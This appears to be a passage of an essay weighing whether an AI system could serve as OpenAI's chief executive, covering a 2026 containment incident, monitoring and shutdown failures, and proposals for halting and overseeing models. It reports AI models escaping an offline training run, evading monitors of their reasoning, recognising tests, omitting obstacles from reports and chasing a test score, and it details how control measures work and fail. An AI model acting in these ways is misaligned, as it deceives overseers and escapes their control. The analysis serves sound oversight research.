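OpenAI tightened its security in August and paused one kind of training for two weeks. On 20 September another research model reached the live internet from a training run that should have been offline, and asked an outside chatbot about a research question. The consequences were trivial, but OpenAI was slow to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

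OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet and monitoring caught it, but detection did little good without a working shutdown.

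Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

If one of those models had been running OpenAI, the pause would have suspended the chief executive. A human deputy would have had to run the company for up to 11 days during a security problem. The model would also have been the first to decide whether to pause, and so whether to switch itself off. Altman had commercial reasons to continue training, but he would have stayed in his job whether or not he paused it.

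### Better conduct that is harder to check

OpenAI's newer models behave better in some respects. When the company introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex reduced these omissions substantially.

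Omissions of this kind would do more damage in a chief executive's reports than in a coding assistant's work. A programmer usually discovers a missing file when the program fails, but directors might never learn that a revenue forecast left out a whole region, because the forecast could be all they see. Instructions helped in Codex, but whoever writes them has to know what the model is likely to leave out.

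The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes passages from the system card, in which OpenAI reports the models' safety tests. According to these passages, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its good results are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave as chief executive.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models also more often got past a monitor that checked only their actions. In that experiment, the researchers had told the models to escape from a weak simulated environment, so the result is evidence of ability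 but little evidence of whether a model would try this unprompted. A board still has to plan for that ability, because it cannot directly observe whether a model is inclined to use it. The institute also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

### Arguments for a handover

The main argument for a handover is that an AI that made better decisions would do more good. If OpenAI's work matters as much as its directors believe, much of the loss from keeping a worse chief executive because he is human would fall on people outside the company. A handover might also improve safety, since a system that read every team's notes could have connected the warning signs of late May with the security incident of 5 July.

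OpenAI could get that benefit from an AI analyst that could read the notes but had no authority over the response. A handover would add to this only when a human chief executive would reject better advice. An advice-only trial would show how often that happens. If Altman rejected good advice twice in 200 decisions, OpenAI would gain little by replacing him.

Supporters can also point out that an AI chief executive would avoid Altman's conflicts of interest because it would have no outside investments. But a system without greed can still pursue the wrong aim. The July agents had no use for money, yet they kept chasing a test score well after it had stopped being useful to them.

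Directors have long tried to control executives' greed with disclosure rules and pay in shares, but they have much less experience with a system that has learned to pursue a measure of success. The people who train the model could also act on personal interest by setting goals that favour certain investors or suppliers.

A better reason to trust an AI chief executive is that OpenAI could keep and inspect everything it read and wrote. Unlike with Altman, the company could also give the same model an old decision again with one fact changed, for instance to see whether a supplier's name had affected the choice.

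The AI's records would be less reliable about its motives. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has shown that a model's written reasoning does not always describe its goals accurately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's earlier research found that the technique can cause a model to hide its intent. Human executives also give false reasons, so a fair comparison would be with their emails and meeting minutes. The AI's records would probably be more complete than those, and a board could rely on them more to establish what the system did than why it did it.

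Rivals could pressure OpenAI into handing control to an AI. If a competitor's AI made decisions in minutes while OpenAI's managers took days, OpenAI might fall behind a company that cared less about safety. Competition may well be why a handover happens, but it is a poor reason to think the handover would be safe. OpenAI's own handover would also put the same pressure on other companies.

Agreements between companies could reduce the pressure. In September Altman alluded to a pact with rivals to slow down, Shontell reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). The leading companies have also signed a letter on "pacing" their work, but Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to change the incentives. That will be difficult while President Trump, quoted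 by Condon, says the United States will not be "putting on brakes".

A company can also stay competitive while delegating less to an AI than supporters of delegation suggest. If a company made 500 decisions a year and people kept only the ten irreversible ones, taking two extra days over each, the delays would total 20 days, and the AI could still make the other 490 decisions at its own speed.

### Gradual disempowerment

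People could also lose control of a company, or of much more, while every AI system did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a long series of sensible delegations could leave people with little influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

They argue that large institutions serve people partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both have to offer something in return. AI could gradually remove that need, since organisations that replace human work or judgment with cheaper, better AI gain an advantage over those that don't. Companies that depend less on people can also use their wealth to influence governments, which may themselves be coming to depend less on people.

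OpenAI's staff had enough influence in 2023 to get Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Suppose the board now let an AI system draft the budget, then allocate the computing power a year later, and choose the heads of department the year after that. Each change might improve the results. But by the end few people would understand how the budget fitted together, and the company might hardly be affected if its staff resigned.

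OpenAI has seen a small version of the problem in a single model. The company paused staff use of a new long-running model after incidents with it. In one, according to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded by monitoring sequences of actions as well as single ones. In the gradual disempowerment argument, however, people take the steps themselves, so there is no faulty model to switch off.

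Sceptics can reply that people have delegated to machines, managers and markets for centuries and have mostly gained from it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced people in some kinds of work but left them necessary for the rest, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at almost everything. That difference is real, but its importance depends on how completely AI replaces people. People might keep a good deal of bargaining power even if only a few tasks still required them.

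A well-aligned AI might also notice the drift and warn people about it, but that depends largely on whose aims it shares. A system that faithfully served OpenAI's commercial interests would have no particular reason to protect the bargaining power of OpenAI's employees or anyone else.

The last step, from less influence to almost none, is the hardest to accept. Most shareholders play no part in running the companies they own, but they still receive their dividends because courts enforce their rights. People could keep control of AI-run companies in the same way if the courts and the officials who carry out their orders still answered to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures to weaken those institutions. Their forecast is about whole societies, and nobody yet has good evidence on how fast this would happen or whether governments would react in time.

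The argument is useful to a board even if that question remains open. Directors usually consider each proposal to delegate on its own merits. They should also ask which decisions people would still make if the proposal were added to all the earlier ones, and whether those people would know enough to make them well.

### Conditions for stopping a model

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Microsoft and OpenAI have each proposed ways to prevent it, but neither designed them for an AI chief executive.

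Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued in October that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. According to The Next Web, he wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task. A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

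OpenAI has built a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company also wants evidence that a model is safe before training goes further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company set out this evidence, and its argument that the system is safe, in a structured document modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power.

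| Proposal | What it requires | Difficulty with an AI chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Nadella's insider rule | An authorised person can stop the model at any time | That person might work for the model |
| Microsoft's draft code | The model accepts shutdown, and fails a task before it works around a rule | It depends on training the model to behave this way, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training |
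| OpenAI's Control Room | Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision, and also if the halt system itself goes down | Someone has to notice the bad decision first |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Evidence and argument about risk before the most advanced training continues | OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" |

Nadella's comparison suits a chief executive because companies already know how to limit insiders. They require two signatures on large payments and have auditors report to the board. Many banks make traders take two consecutive weeks of leave so that a colleague has to look at their books. OpenAI could apply all of these controls to an AI system. These controls fail if the person authorised to apply them owes their job to the system, so that person would have to report to the independent directors.

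Microsoft's draft addresses the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in most directly. If the July agents had followed it, they would have reported that they could not solve their tasks. A board would likewise want an AI chief executive to report that it was about to miss a revenue target. But how well a model follows a written rule depends on its training, and Microsoft will not use the code to guide its own development until a revised version appears in 2027.

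Control Room's main advantage is that it does not rely on the model's cooperation. The speed of its halt matters less than it seems to, because the steps before it can take an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work. If both stages took the full time, the halt would account for about 1 percent of the total. The monitoring also covers things like unauthorised access and data theft, so it would not raise an alarm if an AI chief executive signed a foolish contract that it had every right to sign.

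Safety cases are slower, but to make one a company has to write down what it is relying on. OpenAI had done so before 20 September, so it could quickly say which of its assumptions had failed. It would need a new kind of case for an AI chief executive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model in charge of the staff would fit none of those stages, because the people who apply the safeguards would work for it.

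### Taking the company back

OpenAI could switch off an AI chief executive in seconds, but recovering control of the company could take months. The contracts the model had signed would still bind OpenAI, and the managers it had hired would still be in their posts. OpenAI would also need someone who knew how to do the chief executive's job.

OpenAI saw a hint of this problem during an outage of Codex, which Altman described to John Collison on Cheeky Pint in October. When Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, Altman answered "not all the way", but said the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't. OpenAI's programmers had learned to code before Codex existed, but managers who rose through a company already run by an AI system would have no experience of running it themselves.

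A board that wanted to keep a handover reversible could set some conditions in advance:

- A human deputy runs the company for one week in every quarter with the AI system switched off. This would cost about 8 percent of whatever the system adds, and it would reveal lost skills while people could still relearn them.
- People who report to the independent directors hold the bank mandates, the master passwords and control of the halt system.
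- The system cannot change its own monitoring, the training of its successor or the jobs of the people who check it.
- Its authority expires after six months unless the directors vote to renew it.

The expiry date on the system's authority would probably help most. Directors who want to dismiss a successful chief executive need evidence and some courage, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it ran short of support within days. If the system's authority lapsed by default, the directors who wanted to keep it would have to argue for renewal. They might still renew it out of habit, but they would have to do so on the record twice a year.

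### Chief executive or adviser

These conditions raise the question of whether an AI that people can overrule at any moment would be a chief executive. Being easy to remove does not settle the question, because OpenAI's board can dismiss Altman at any time and he is still the company's chief executive.

An AI system would be running the company if its decisions took effect without anyone's approval, even if the chairman could halt the system. If a person had to approve each decision first, the AI would be an adviser, even if its title were chief executive.

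In practice, an AI adviser is in charge once the people approving its recommendations stop reading them. An AI chief executive can also end up merely drafting proposals if directors step in often enough. The number of vetoes alone would not show which arrangement a company had, because two years without one could mean that the system was excellent or that nobody was paying attention. Planting errors to see whether anyone catches them would help to tell these apart.

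It also matters who can overrule the system. If Altman could reverse any decision at any time, he would effectively still be the chief executive, with a very capable adviser he could blame for unpopular choices. Because he would give up little control, this arrangement may be compatible with his later view that handing control to AI is a "terrible idea". If only the independent directors could intervene, and they met a few times a year, the AI would run OpenAI between meetings.

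OpenAI could reasonably let an AI system run an area like advertising on those terms. It would need a person to make the decisions about training and safety, with the AI as an adviser, at least until people can check a model's conduct without relying on the model's own account or on similar models. Those decisions are the part of Altman's job that matters most to everyone outside the company.
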